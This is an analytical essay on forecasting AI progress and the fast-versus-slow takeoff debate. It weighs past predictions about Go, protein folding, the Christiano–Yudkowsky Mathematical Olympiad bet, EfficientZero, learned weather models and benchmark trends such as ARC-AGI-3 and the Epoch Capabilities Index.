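In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, told Wired that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap, though he added that he didn't like making predictions. DeepMind's researchers wrote in January 2016 that people had thought a win over any professional was at least a decade away.

Coulom's guess implied that programs would reach an even game with the best professionals in 2024, but the existing trend implied about 2018. Programs had been gaining about one handicap stone a year, and just before AlphaGo the best professionals could still give them about three stones. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, eight years before Coulom's date. Measured in stones, six of those years were pessimism relative to the trend and two were a break in the trend. Elo ratings give a different split. The version that beat Lee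 was about five years ahead of the trend on that scale, so programs improving at the old rate would have reached its strength in about 2021. That makes only three of the eight years pessimism and five a break in the trend. Coulom also had some reason to be pessimistic, since programs had been improving more slowly against professionals after 2012.

Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, and he lost 4–1. He had seen only AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, and DeepMind had improved the program for another five months before the match. By DeepMind's ratings, it gained about 600 points in that time, enough for the new version to beat the old one in about 97% of games. So Lee may have judged the version he saw quite accurately and still been wrong about the match.

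Some people expected AlphaGo to beat Lee. In a 2021 discussion of AI progress with Yudkowsky, Shulman explained why he had bet on AlphaGo. He had considered the earlier trend, DeepMind's spending, an extrapolation from the version that beat Fan Hui, and how DeepMind would decide when to try a match. A company that can test its program in private and choose the date will seldom issue a challenge it expects to lose.

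Anyone could have reasoned the same way from public information, but extrapolating the trend alone would have put the win at least a year or two later. Shulman gave this account five years after the match and did not state his odds or his stake, so it is better evidence that the win was foreseeable than of how confident a careful observer should have been.

### Protein folding in 2018 and 2020

AlQuraishi used the question "What just happened?" in the title of his account of the 2018 protein contest. But he estimated that AlphaFold was only 1.6 years ahead of the recent trend. Much of the shock was therefore that a technology company had beaten university specialists at its first attempt.

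The reaction in 2020 had more to do with the result itself. Venki Ramakrishnan, a structural biologist and Nobel laureate, said AlphaFold 2 had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted. Progress had sped up since 2012, so anyone who still expected the result to take decades was relying on an old trend. Scores had moved little in the ten years before 2012, and people who remembered that period could easily have expected such a long wait.

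Even AlQuraishi, who was following the recent trend, had expected scores like AlphaFold 2's only in 2027 to 2029. Extended in a straight line, that trend reaches a score of 90 in 2026, six years after AlphaFold 2's result in 2020. So six years of his miss came from a break in the trend, and only the other one to three came from pessimism, which was reasonable because the last points are the hardest to gain.

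Secrecy does not fully explain those six years. DeepMind developed AlphaFold 2 out of public view, and a contest held every two years makes any rapid climb look like a sudden jump. But the gap between contests can hide only two years of work, and in those two years DeepMind gained roughly what the field would have gained in seven at its earlier rate. Regular updates from DeepMind would have spread out the surprise without removing it. Of all the missed forecasts about Go and proteins, AlQuraishi's best supports the abrupt view, because he knew the trend and the result still came far ahead of it.

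### Claims to have seen it coming

Yudkowsky often argued as though AlphaGo had embarrassed people who expect smooth progress. Christiano objected that AlphaGo hadn't surprised him, and that Yudkowsky kept telling him what Christiano's view should have predicted. In a debate he and colleagues held in September 2021, Christiano said that one expert's "really bad forecast", which DeepMind's marketing had picked out, shouldn't have influenced Yudkowsky's thinking so much.

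Yudkowsky replied that people deserve no credit for being unsurprised afterwards, since somebody can always find a smooth graph in hindsight. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky's own view was too loose to test. If one person says strange things may happen and another says they seldom do, no single event can show who is right until both give numbers.

Both were partly right. Christiano's position is sound for the victory over Lee, which came only a few years early. It is weaker for AlphaGo Zero, because he himself estimated that DeepMind was about ten years ahead of the trend by then. Neither could cite a dated forecast of the result.

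*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews some 700 pages of Yudkowsky and Hanson's arguments from 2008 to 2013 and considers, for each prediction, whose followers would have been more surprised by the next fifteen years. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, was a dead end. He also looks right that AI would arrive before anyone could copy a human brain into a computer. Hanson was right that different projects would come to share designs and improvements, and that computing power would matter a great deal. The review gives Hanson a slight edge overall and recommends ignoring anyone who claims a great track record without naming specific predictions.

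Their disagreement about sharing matters directly for takeoff. Yudkowsky expected each project's improvements to stay within that project, which would help one project pull away from the rest of the world. In practice, an improvement to the transformer can help with speech, images and text, no matter who discovers it.

### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano wanted predictions that he and Yudkowsky could score later, but their views were hard to bet on. Yudkowsky offered some events that he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than under his own, such as world output doubling in four years or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Betting on economic growth was difficult because Yudkowsky would win only when the world was about to end.

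In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky suspected that automated theorem proving needed a key trick, much as Go had needed neural networks combined with search. He said he wouldn't be surprised if shocking headlines in 2023 were followed by an AI winning gold in 2024. Christiano gave that about a 1% chance. Forecasters on Metaculus gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and their median date was 2039.

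Christiano first put the probability that an AI would win gold by the end of 2025 below 4%. He then looked through ten past contests and found that in some years a contestant could win gold by solving only four of the six problems. He thought gold looked possible for a very impressive program in two of the ten contests, tough but possible in four, and unlikely in four. An AI would have several attempts and might get an easy set of problems, so he raised his estimate to 8%.

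Christiano set out the final terms in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to reach a gold-medal score under the time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability of this at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth. He wouldn't have been surprised by a silver or bronze medal, and put the chance of one at perhaps 20%.

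The terms were still slightly vague. Yudkowsky had referred to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. A trader on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued that a new model should count if it solved the 2024 problems without having seen them. Christiano replied that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

### What happened in July 2025

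Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI evaluated its own model without officially entering. OpenAI had three former medallists grade each proof.

Both models worked within the students' time limits, which mattered for the bet. DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024 but took up to three days on some problems, as the programmer Simon Willison points out on his blog.

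Yudkowsky won on the gold medal. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that the prediction market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed it. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule, so his scepticism about the hardest problem held up.

The exam was also unusually favorable to AI models. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. DeepMind's 2024 system had solved a problem rated 40, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, could solve the problem rated 25 if it had four attempts. Epoch therefore sees the gold medals mainly as a gain in reliability, since each laboratory submitted one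 answer per problem and made no logical errors in the five proofs. Yudkowsky might have lost the bet if the same models had taken a more typical exam.

Some insiders thought there was a break in the trend. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's IMO effort, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that when he joined the company he had thought gold in 2025 "really unlikely". His colleague Noam Brown, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), said Wei had taken up an idea few people believed in, and that the result surprised even many researchers at OpenAI. Secrecy towards the public can't explain surprise inside the company. Wei's small team also succeeded with an unpopular idea, as Yudkowsky had said to expect.

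But Google matched OpenAI's score in the same week, using what Brown called a somewhat different approach. A smaller company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with a system that wrote its proofs in a formal language for a computer to check. If one discovery had produced a leap, the other companies should have been well behind. The fact that all three succeeded at about the same time suggests that general progress had brought the medal within reach of any serious attempt.

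The history of public forecasts also makes a sudden break unlikely. In July 2021 the median forecast for a gold medal was 2043. It moved to 2029 in July 2022, 2028 in 2023, and 2026 in 2024. The error had therefore fallen from 18 years to 4 three years before the medals were won in 2025. Most of the original error arose because forecasters had almost no trend to follow and assumed that the problem was very hard. By the last year their forecast was only about a year too late, although bettors still considered gold unlikely just before it happened.

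### What one result is worth

Christiano had said in advance that if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit. One bit doubles the odds in someone's favour. The figure comes from dividing the probability each forecaster gave to what happened:

$$\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2 \qquad\qquad \frac{1 - 0.08}{1 - 0.16} = \frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 1.10$$

The ratio on the left applies if an AI wins gold, and the ratio on the right would have favoured Christiano if no AI had won. Someone who trusted the two men equally before July 2025 should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67%. Someone who had favoured Christiano by four to one should still favour him, but only by two to one.

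Bets like this one are a slow way to find out who is right. Suppose Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly correct. He would gain one bit in 16% of such bets and lose about 0.13 bits in the other 84%, for an average gain of

$$0.16 \times 1 - 0.84 \times 0.13 \approx 0.05 \text{ bits}$$

The two sides have settled one bet, but he would need about 20 independent bets to expect one bit of evidence in his favor, and nearly 70 to expect odds of ten to one.

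Even a factor of two is too large an update about takeoff. The ratio comes from two men's guesses about a contest they had thought about only briefly. Christiano warned that the bet tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Investment in theorem proving had been low and there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, so the outcome could be only weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. One commenter suggested multiplying Yudkowsky's weight by 1.05 instead of 2. If the evidence for a fast takeoff is equally weak, someone who gave it one chance in three should move to about 34%, rather than the 50% implied by a factor of two.

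Christiano had been willing to update more than that. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3. It would suggest to him that social factors and engineering effort, rather than slow, smooth scaling, limited progress. He also said he would update less if the AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

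His reason doesn't fit the actual result well. OpenAI's researchers said they had done very little work specific to the Olympiad, and credited general training methods and a model that could think for hours. Google gave its model some hints and a collection of good solutions, but it also used a general language model. If those accounts are accurate, the medal came more from broad progress in AI than from a special engineering project like the one that won at Go.

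### Forecasters who keep guessing low

Larger groups have also underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

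Both groups were generally competent forecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. Language models scored much higher than the forecasters expected on MATH, a set of competition problems, on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. Wei also underestimated progress in 2021, when he predicted that AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

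People can make this mistake even when a trend continues unchanged. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and has just gone from 2 to 4. A forecaster who expects it to keep gaining 2 a year will predict 10 in three years' time, but it will reach 32, about three times the forecast. Forecasters who reason this way will repeatedly miss in the same direction, as the Institute's did on all three benchmarks.

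The benchmark results don't rule out a break in the trend either. The same few models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, so a single unexpected advance in language models could have made all three forecasts wrong. One could test this by fitting trends to only the scores available in 2022 and comparing later results with them. If the later results lie on those trends, the forecasters were too pessimistic, but results far above them would give the abrupt view some support.

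Later revisions point more towards pessimism among forecasters about the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on answers from April and May, found that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. Forecasters who have fully absorbed a trend should revise downwards about as often as upwards. One break could cause one large correction, but a long run of upward revisions suggests that forecasters still expect progress to be slower than it has been.

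## Whether the neglect explanation can be proved wrong

People usually offer the neglect explanation after a jump. They look back at the field, find that few researchers were working on it, and conclude that the jump was unsurprising. But almost any field looks neglected if one defines it narrowly enough, so the explanation may be impossible to disprove.

A commenter on Christiano and Yudkowsky's November 2021 debate objected that whether a field counts as crowded depends on how one describes it. When the Wright brothers flew, hardly anyone was working on heavier-than-air flight, but quite a few people were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. The commenter then imagined a small group building world-changing AI with some "Technology X". Afterwards, a follower of Christiano could say that AI had been crowded but Technology X had not, so the event would not disprove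 the theory.

AI Impacts gives a trivial example of how a narrow metric can produce a discontinuity. The number of Xootr scooters, a single brand, went from zero to one on the first day of production, which is an infinite discontinuity. A count of scooters of all brands would have shown no noticeable jump.

Astral Codex Ten describes a related habit, "reference class tennis", in which people argue by trading comparisons. One person says AI progress will be slow because computers took decades to become useful, and another says it will be fast because nuclear bombs went from impossible to able to destroy a city in a day. Someone who can choose a field's boundary after seeing the result has much the same freedom to pick whatever supports their view.

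### Drawing the boundary around the task

Christiano replied that he draws the boundary around the task people want done, whatever method they use. He would be surprised if an obscure technology rapidly overtook the best existing methods for a task people care about a lot, even one as broad as making money. He said this happens sometimes but accounts for a minority of progress.

The commenter asked how small startups can succeed where large companies fail. Christiano answered that startups making sudden technical leaps account for a very small share of technological progress. Another participant said the test should include the startups that failed. If startups as a group returned 100% while the rest of the economy returned 5%, something would be wrong with Christiano's model. If they returned 10%, they would just be earning a normal reward for risk.

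AI Impacts offers another way to set the boundary. It argues that if a new technology matters, some broader measure that people already tracked should jump too. For instance, an AI with a revolutionary new ability should also suddenly get better at turning resources into profit. A jump that doesn't show up on any broader measure was probably unimportant.

Defining the field by its task also makes the neglect explanation harder to defend. Christiano has two premises, that crowded fields seldom make giant jumps and that valuable problems attract crowds. Suppose a sudden jump in Technology X transforms the economy. A defender can save the first premise by saying that hardly anybody was working on X. But X was worth trillions of dollars, so this contradicts the second premise.

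Christiano allows that people may not realise a domain is about to become profitable, so a defender of the neglect explanation could still say that nobody could have foreseen the profits. That claim is harder to check than how many people were working in the domain.

The commenter raised two further difficulties. First, progress looks smoother when averaged over many small fields, but someone has to decide how much each field counts. The Manhattan Project might be a small jump in military technology as a whole, yet its effect on the world was enormous. Second, a new idea may change the speed of progress without causing a jump, and anyone extrapolating from the earlier trend would then get the future wrong. Christiano said this picture was broadly compatible with his own view, so a sudden change of speed would not refute it.

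A third participant, who also expects continuous progress, gave a more specific version, in which an outsider extrapolating the trends of Technology X and its rivals could identify the winner at least three years before transformative AI. This version would be wrong if nobody could have identified the winner three years ahead.

### EfficientZero

Participants in the debate have applied the neglect explanation to EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari video games from two hours of play. A team based mainly at Tsinghua University released it in autumn 2021. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, reported that it averaged 194.3% of human performance across the games and reached 109.0% in the median game. No program had beaten the human average with so little play. An earlier program, DQN, had reached roughly similar scores with 500 times as much data.

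The team wanted methods that could work outside games, where experience is hard to get. AlphaZero played 21 million games in training, which would take a professional playing five games a day about 11,500 years.

EfficientZero builds on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of its game and uses that model to search through possible moves. MuZero trains its model only to predict rewards, good moves and the value of each position, which gives it little to learn from two hours of play. EfficientZero also compares the state its model predicted with the state that followed, so every step supplies hundreds of numbers to learn from.

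Ye and colleagues made two other changes. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over several steps, whereas MuZero predicts each reward separately. The total can be easier to predict. In Pong, for example, it is hard to say exactly when a player will miss the ball, but easy to say that a player who stands still will miss it soon. EfficientZero also uses its model to correct value estimates based on games it played before it had improved.

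Yudkowsky told Christiano that the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view. It came from the part of AI research that Yudkowsky considered most AGI-like, and DeepMind had put substantial effort into MuZero.

EfficientZero's mean score was about 2.8 times the previous best, and its median about 2.6 times. Shah thought a gain of roughly that size was significant but not crazy. Yudkowsky said that multiples of a score mean little, and that the useful question was how much more play the old method would need to catch up. DeepMind had trained MuZero on 200 million frames of play, against 100,000 for EfficientZero, so the most anyone could claim was a factor of 2,000. Gwern, a writer who follows AI research, extrapolated from a graph in the paper and guessed that the version of MuZero that needed the least play would still need about four times as much as EfficientZero.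 Two days later, the paper's first author told Yudkowsky by email that the team hadn't measured how much more play MuZero would need, because the runs would cost too much.

Yudkowsky thought Christiano still had to "defy or excuse" a large jump, either by denying that it was large or by saying that nobody had worked hard on the problem since MuZero. But if Christiano explained the jump by neglect, Yudkowsky wanted it on record that the research leading to AGI might be just as neglected.

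In the transcript of his discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano rejected the choice, saying that facts about the field make a fourfold gain in a year more or less likely but never reduce its probability to zero. If DeepMind had spent at least as much effort as the new team on learning from little play and made no progress, he would have given a similar-sized project only a 10 to 20% chance of big progress. Big progress would have surprised him more if DeepMind had tried much harder than that, and much less if it had hardly tried.

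He also compared the gain with the earlier trend. He guessed that the best methods had become four times as efficient in one year and twice as efficient in the next, so another factor of four was "not mindblowing". Those two years average out at a factor of √8, or about 2.8, a year. On a logarithmic scale, the discontinuity formula then gives

$$D = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 2.8} - 1 \approx 0.3 \text{ years}$$

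Even a tenfold gain would have been only about 1.2 years ahead of the trend. But that trend is unreliable because it is based on two years of guesses, and Christiano suspected that the true gain was more than fourfold.

### Excuse or prediction

Christiano may have just been redefining the field. Plenty of people had worked on Atari games, but he was relying on a narrower field, Atari games learned in two hours. The boundary objection applies to this kind of move.

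The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that DeepMind's neglect of the problem counts against Christiano's model. In that model, people working towards AGI are supposed to make progress smooth, and DeepMind believed that learning from less data and progress on games both lay on the path to AGI. Christiano replied that learning Atari in two hours wasn't a very interesting problem and had tiny economic relevance. He put perhaps a 50% chance on DeepMind agreeing. When Ngo asked why DeepMind had then put so much work into other Atari programs, Christiano answered that only two of its blog posts in four years had been about Atari. Shah, who worked at DeepMind, was confident that at least some of his colleagues cared about the problem.

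In Christiano's favour, he guessed in his first reply, before he knew the facts, that DeepMind hadn't optimised MuZero for learning from little play. He then found that MuZero had never held the record on this test. The record belonged to SPR, a method from a much smaller academic group. He thought that simply combining SPR's better predictions of what would happen next with MuZero's better search would have beaten the record.

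More evidence arrived the same day. Beth Barnes, another researcher in the discussion, had wondered why DeepMind hadn't tried EfficientZero's main idea, which people had been talking about since about 2018. A friend there told her that it had. The idea hadn't helped when data was plentiful, so DeepMind had apparently ignored it for a while. DeepMind had also just released a paper with similar results, in which adding SPR's prediction method to MuZero made it about twice as efficient.

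Karnofsky asked why Yudkowsky hadn't dropped the charge as soon as the estimate fell to a factor of four. Yudkowsky said he had first expected a factor of 10 to 100. He agreed that fourfold progress in two years was the normal speed of software improvement and was no problem for Christiano's view.

Three weeks later, Christiano listed three facts that favoured his view. The gain was smaller than Yudkowsky had first thought, DeepMind had similar results, and DeepMind hadn't cared much about the measure. If just one of the three had been true, he said, he would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky conceded a "Bayes point", meaning a small amount of evidence. He partly blamed himself for rushing to share exciting news, since the most exciting claims are the most likely to be exaggerated.

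The neglect explanation therefore implied checkable claims about EfficientZero, and those claims were correct. This was an easy test because the jump turned out to be small.

### What would count against it

Christiano said that big applications of AI that came from clever insights in uncrowded domains would count against his view. An application close to transformative AI would falsify it, and even one a few orders of magnitude smaller would seriously challenge it. He would have been very surprised, for example, if the Atari paper had turned out to be crucial to making robots learn, because much larger teams at laboratories with over $100 million in funding were working on that problem.

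The test already assumes that the domain is uncrowded, so he can't defend his explanation by drawing the boundary between crowded and uncrowded in hindsight. The size of the result counts against him. But he also said that people should put numbers on "big" and "crowded" before using the test, and neither he nor Yudkowsky did. Protein folding had plenty of scientists but little commercial money, so without those numbers it could be classed as either crowded or uncrowded.

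AI Impacts would take the case for a sudden leap more seriously if there were a substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already tried to improve. If substantial means ten years of progress, Go and protein folding each meet only one of these two conditions. AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of its trend, but few people had been working on Go. Many groups were competing to predict protein structures, but AlphaFold 2 was probably five to nine years ahead. AI Impacts would also be more persuaded if very simple inventions turned out to cause discontinuities often, and if there were strong reasons to think intelligence was unusually simple. Historians could check now how often simple inventions cause discontinuities.

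Shulman's test is a sharp kink in programming or Putnam results caused by one group's discovery. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad doesn't count, because more than one group succeeded there. Shulman and Yudkowsky disagreed about how large the discovery would have to be, because Yudkowsky doubted that sharp improvements need anything much bigger than the transformer. Yudkowsky was also surprised that Christiano might accept the test. Each test applies only to the person who proposed it, so the neglect explanation could fail by Shulman's standard without failing by Christiano's.

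### What one jump is worth

Even with clear tests, a single jump would seldom settle much. Suppose the neglect explanation gives a jump in a certain kind of result a 10% chance, and the abrupt view gives it 20%. A jump doubles the odds in favour of the abrupt view, since 0.20/0.10 = 2. An uneventful result shifts them slightly the other way, by 0.90/0.80 = 1.125. The number of uneventful results needed to cancel one jump is

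$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.125} \approx 5.9$$

The abrupt view therefore becomes more likely if more than about one result in seven is a jump. Yudkowsky said that even jerky progress looks slow nearly all the time, so he expected Christiano to gain a little credit in most weeks and expected to win back more himself every year or two.

Suppose 30 independent results include six jumps, exactly the rate the abrupt view predicted. Someone who started with even odds could end up with very different odds depending on whether they excuse some of those jumps as the result of neglect.

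| How they count the results | Where the odds end up |
|---|---|
| They count all 30 | 3.8 to 1 for the abrupt view |
| They notice only the six jumps | 64 to 1 for the abrupt view |
| They excuse the jumps but keep the 24 uneventful results | 17 to 1 for the neglect explanation |

In the last row, the defender decides after each jump that the field was empty and that a jump there had a 20% chance all along, so the jump doesn't count against the neglect explanation. But the defender mistakenly keeps counting uneventful results in equally empty fields as support for the explanation, even though a jump in those fields had the same 20% chance under both views.

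Yudkowsky made nearly this complaint. He had earlier posted a graph of AI records as possible evidence for Christiano's view. If EfficientZero hardly counted because nobody was making money from it, he said, then most of the graph shouldn't count either. Christiano answered that most things people work hard on improve gradually, and that he would rather make predictions in advance. That preference is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a fair count still has to exclude neglected fields whether or not they improved suddenly.

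### Weather forecasting under a fixed rule

A rule chosen beforehand would prevent this. For example, someone could have written down in 2018 that the field is everyone trying to make global weather forecasts more accurate, by any method. The field would count as crowded if hundreds of specialists had had steady funding for at least ten years. A jump in a crowded field would count against the neglect explanation if it put forecasts more than ten years ahead of their earlier trend.

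Weather forecasting is crowded by this standard. Governments have funded it for decades, and national weather services run some of the world's largest computers and compare their accuracy on shared measures. Forecasts had been gaining about a day of range per decade, so a five-day forecast was roughly as accurate as a four-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

The weather services' main models calculate forecasts from the laws of physics. Around 2023, models that learned from past weather, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, overtook them on most standard measures of accuracy. The method came from outside the field, as it had in Go.

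Forecasts had been improving by about a day per decade, so a learned model would need a full day's lead to reach the ten-year bar. When learned models overtook the older ones, their lead was typically a matter of hours. A lead of half a day would equal about five years of progress, similar to AlphaGo's lead when it beat Lee Sedol. The exact figure varies with the measure and the forecast range.

Visible progress also preceded the crossing. Researchers had been publishing cruder learned forecasts for about five years and set up a shared benchmark in 2020, and by 2022 the best learned models were getting close to the public services. The new models also depended on the old field because they learned from decades of weather records that the services had reconstructed with their own physical models.

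So the neglect explanation survives, but only narrowly, because a lead of several years is more than it would lead one to expect in such a well-funded field. The rule counts everyone who was trying to improve the forecast, so a defender can't excuse the lead by saying that few people had worked on learned forecasts. The bigger weakness is that nobody wrote the rule down in 2018. Anyone who chooses a ten-year bar now already knows roughly how large the lead was, and with a three-year bar the same case would probably count against the neglect explanation.

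### Whether the abrupt view is easier to refute

Shah thought the two sides might not find a bet that would resolve in time. In his summary, they agreed on basically everything that would happen before the point when Yudkowsky expects the crucial ability to appear. Years of smooth progress before then would be only weak evidence against Yudkowsky.

The moment might not be visible on a graph either. Yudkowsky said that a tenfold improvement could start the kind of takeoff he had in mind, but he thought a much more likely trigger was an innovation that made an impossible step possible with a lot of computing power. In the story he was drafting, the innovation let an AI keep learning as it worked, but it looked like an improvement of only 20%, so nobody measuring efficiency would have noticed anything unusual.

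Christiano tried to draw a testable claim from this by asking about machine translation. Yudkowsky had said that people could keep missing good ideas in translation for an arbitrarily long time. Christiano argued that if the leading AI developers were likely to lose to an unexpected idea, Google's translation team should be at similar risk. He asked why the chance would be about 50% for transformative AI but under 10% for translation. Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure that was where they disagreed, and they moved on to human evolution.

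We can test the abrupt view by asking how much money AI will earn before takeoff. A contributor to a later discussion supposed that the answer was equally likely to fall in any of the six tenfold steps between $10 million and $10 trillion a year. If AI earns $1 billion a year and takeoff hasn't happened, two of the six steps have passed. The abrupt view gave takeoff a one-third chance of happening by then, so the odds shift by a factor of 1.5 towards a slow takeoff. At $100 billion a year, four steps have passed and the factor is three.

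The calculation works only if people who expect a fast takeoff commit to a range of revenue in which they expect it to happen. If someone says that takeoff could come at any level of revenue and won't say which levels are likelier, revenue growth without a takeoff doesn't count against their view.

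## Whether jumps on single tasks appear in broad measures of AI progress

A jump on one task would be better evidence about takeoff if AI's abilities jumped more broadly at the same time. Scores on two recent tests rose steeply. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. People can solve all of the games, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released them in March 2026, the best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% fourteen months later. Epoch corrected the problem set in between, so those two scores come from slightly different versions of the test.

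The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose at a nearly constant 14 to 16 points a year over the same period. Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the record-setting models up to June 2026. Extended to Astra's release in September, the line reaches 165.3. Epoch's page on Astra lists its score as 167, which is about six weeks ahead of the trend by AI Impacts' formula. Yet ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called the same model "a noticeable step-function change".

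Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. The foundation's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, up from 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored about 30% in July. A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, and Astra scored 99.9% with it. Many people compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that those are different tests. Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, so poor memory between moves probably accounted for much of its lower score on the Standard harness.

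### How the index is built

Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index. Few models have taken all of them, so Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from the models that took several. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. The formula has the same shape as the Elo formula for Go players, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Epoch estimates all three quantities together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

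*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, makes no assumption about how capability grows with time or computing power, so the straight line isn't built into the method.

On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores can rise sharply while general capability rises steadily. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, an older test from the ARC Prize Foundation. The table shows how long a score would take to climb from 20% to 80% if the index gained 14 points a year.

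| Benchmark | Slope | Index points needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 35 | 2.5 years |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 13 | 11 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 0.34 | 8 | 7 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | about 0.48 | 6 | 5 months |

The last two slopes are rough estimates of how steeply scores on those tests would have to rise with the index for gains on the index to explain them. The ARC-AGI-3 estimate uses the rise from Opus 4.6, at 155 points on the index, to Astra, at 167. The FrontierMath estimate starts from the best model of early July 2025, at about 147.5. Neither slope is implausible, so steady general progress could have produced most of both rises.

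The index doesn't fully explain scores on ARC-AGI-3, though. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are only half a point apart on the index, which should correspond to a gap of about two percentage points on this test at Sol's level. But Sol scored 7.8% and Opus 5 scored 30%. Some of the abilities needed for the games must therefore count for little in the index.

### Long chains of steps

Scores on a benchmark may rise steeply because its tasks have many steps that must all go right. If a task has *n* independent steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With 32 steps, a model that is 90% reliable on each step succeeds about 3% of the time, and one that is 97% reliable succeeds about 38% of the time.

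Suppose a task has 32 independent steps that must all succeed, and the error rate per step starts at 10% and halves every year. Success on the whole task goes from 3% to 19%, then 44%, then 67%. The error rate falls steadily, but a graph of completed tasks appears to show a sudden jump. The same arithmetic applies to cyberattacks with many stages. Real steps are seldom independent, because a model that notices its mistakes can go back and fix them. This makes long tasks easier than the formula implies, but learning to notice mistakes could itself produce a sharp rise.

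ARC-AGI-3 has a different kind of threshold. The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it could solve. On the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. If many of the games become understandable at about the same level of capability, the average score will jump when models reach that level.

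A person who needs all 32 steps done gets a real jump in usefulness. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that the last few per cent of a technology can supply most of its effect. But someone who measured reliability on single steps could have predicted the jump, as Christiano would expect. The jump is therefore poor evidence for choosing between their views, though it shows why people should track the parts of a task as well as the whole.

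### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, but performance rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

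Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the sharpness of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model's chance of success is roughly the product of its chances on each digit, so steady improvement on the digits can look like a sudden jump in the score. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same family of models improved smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

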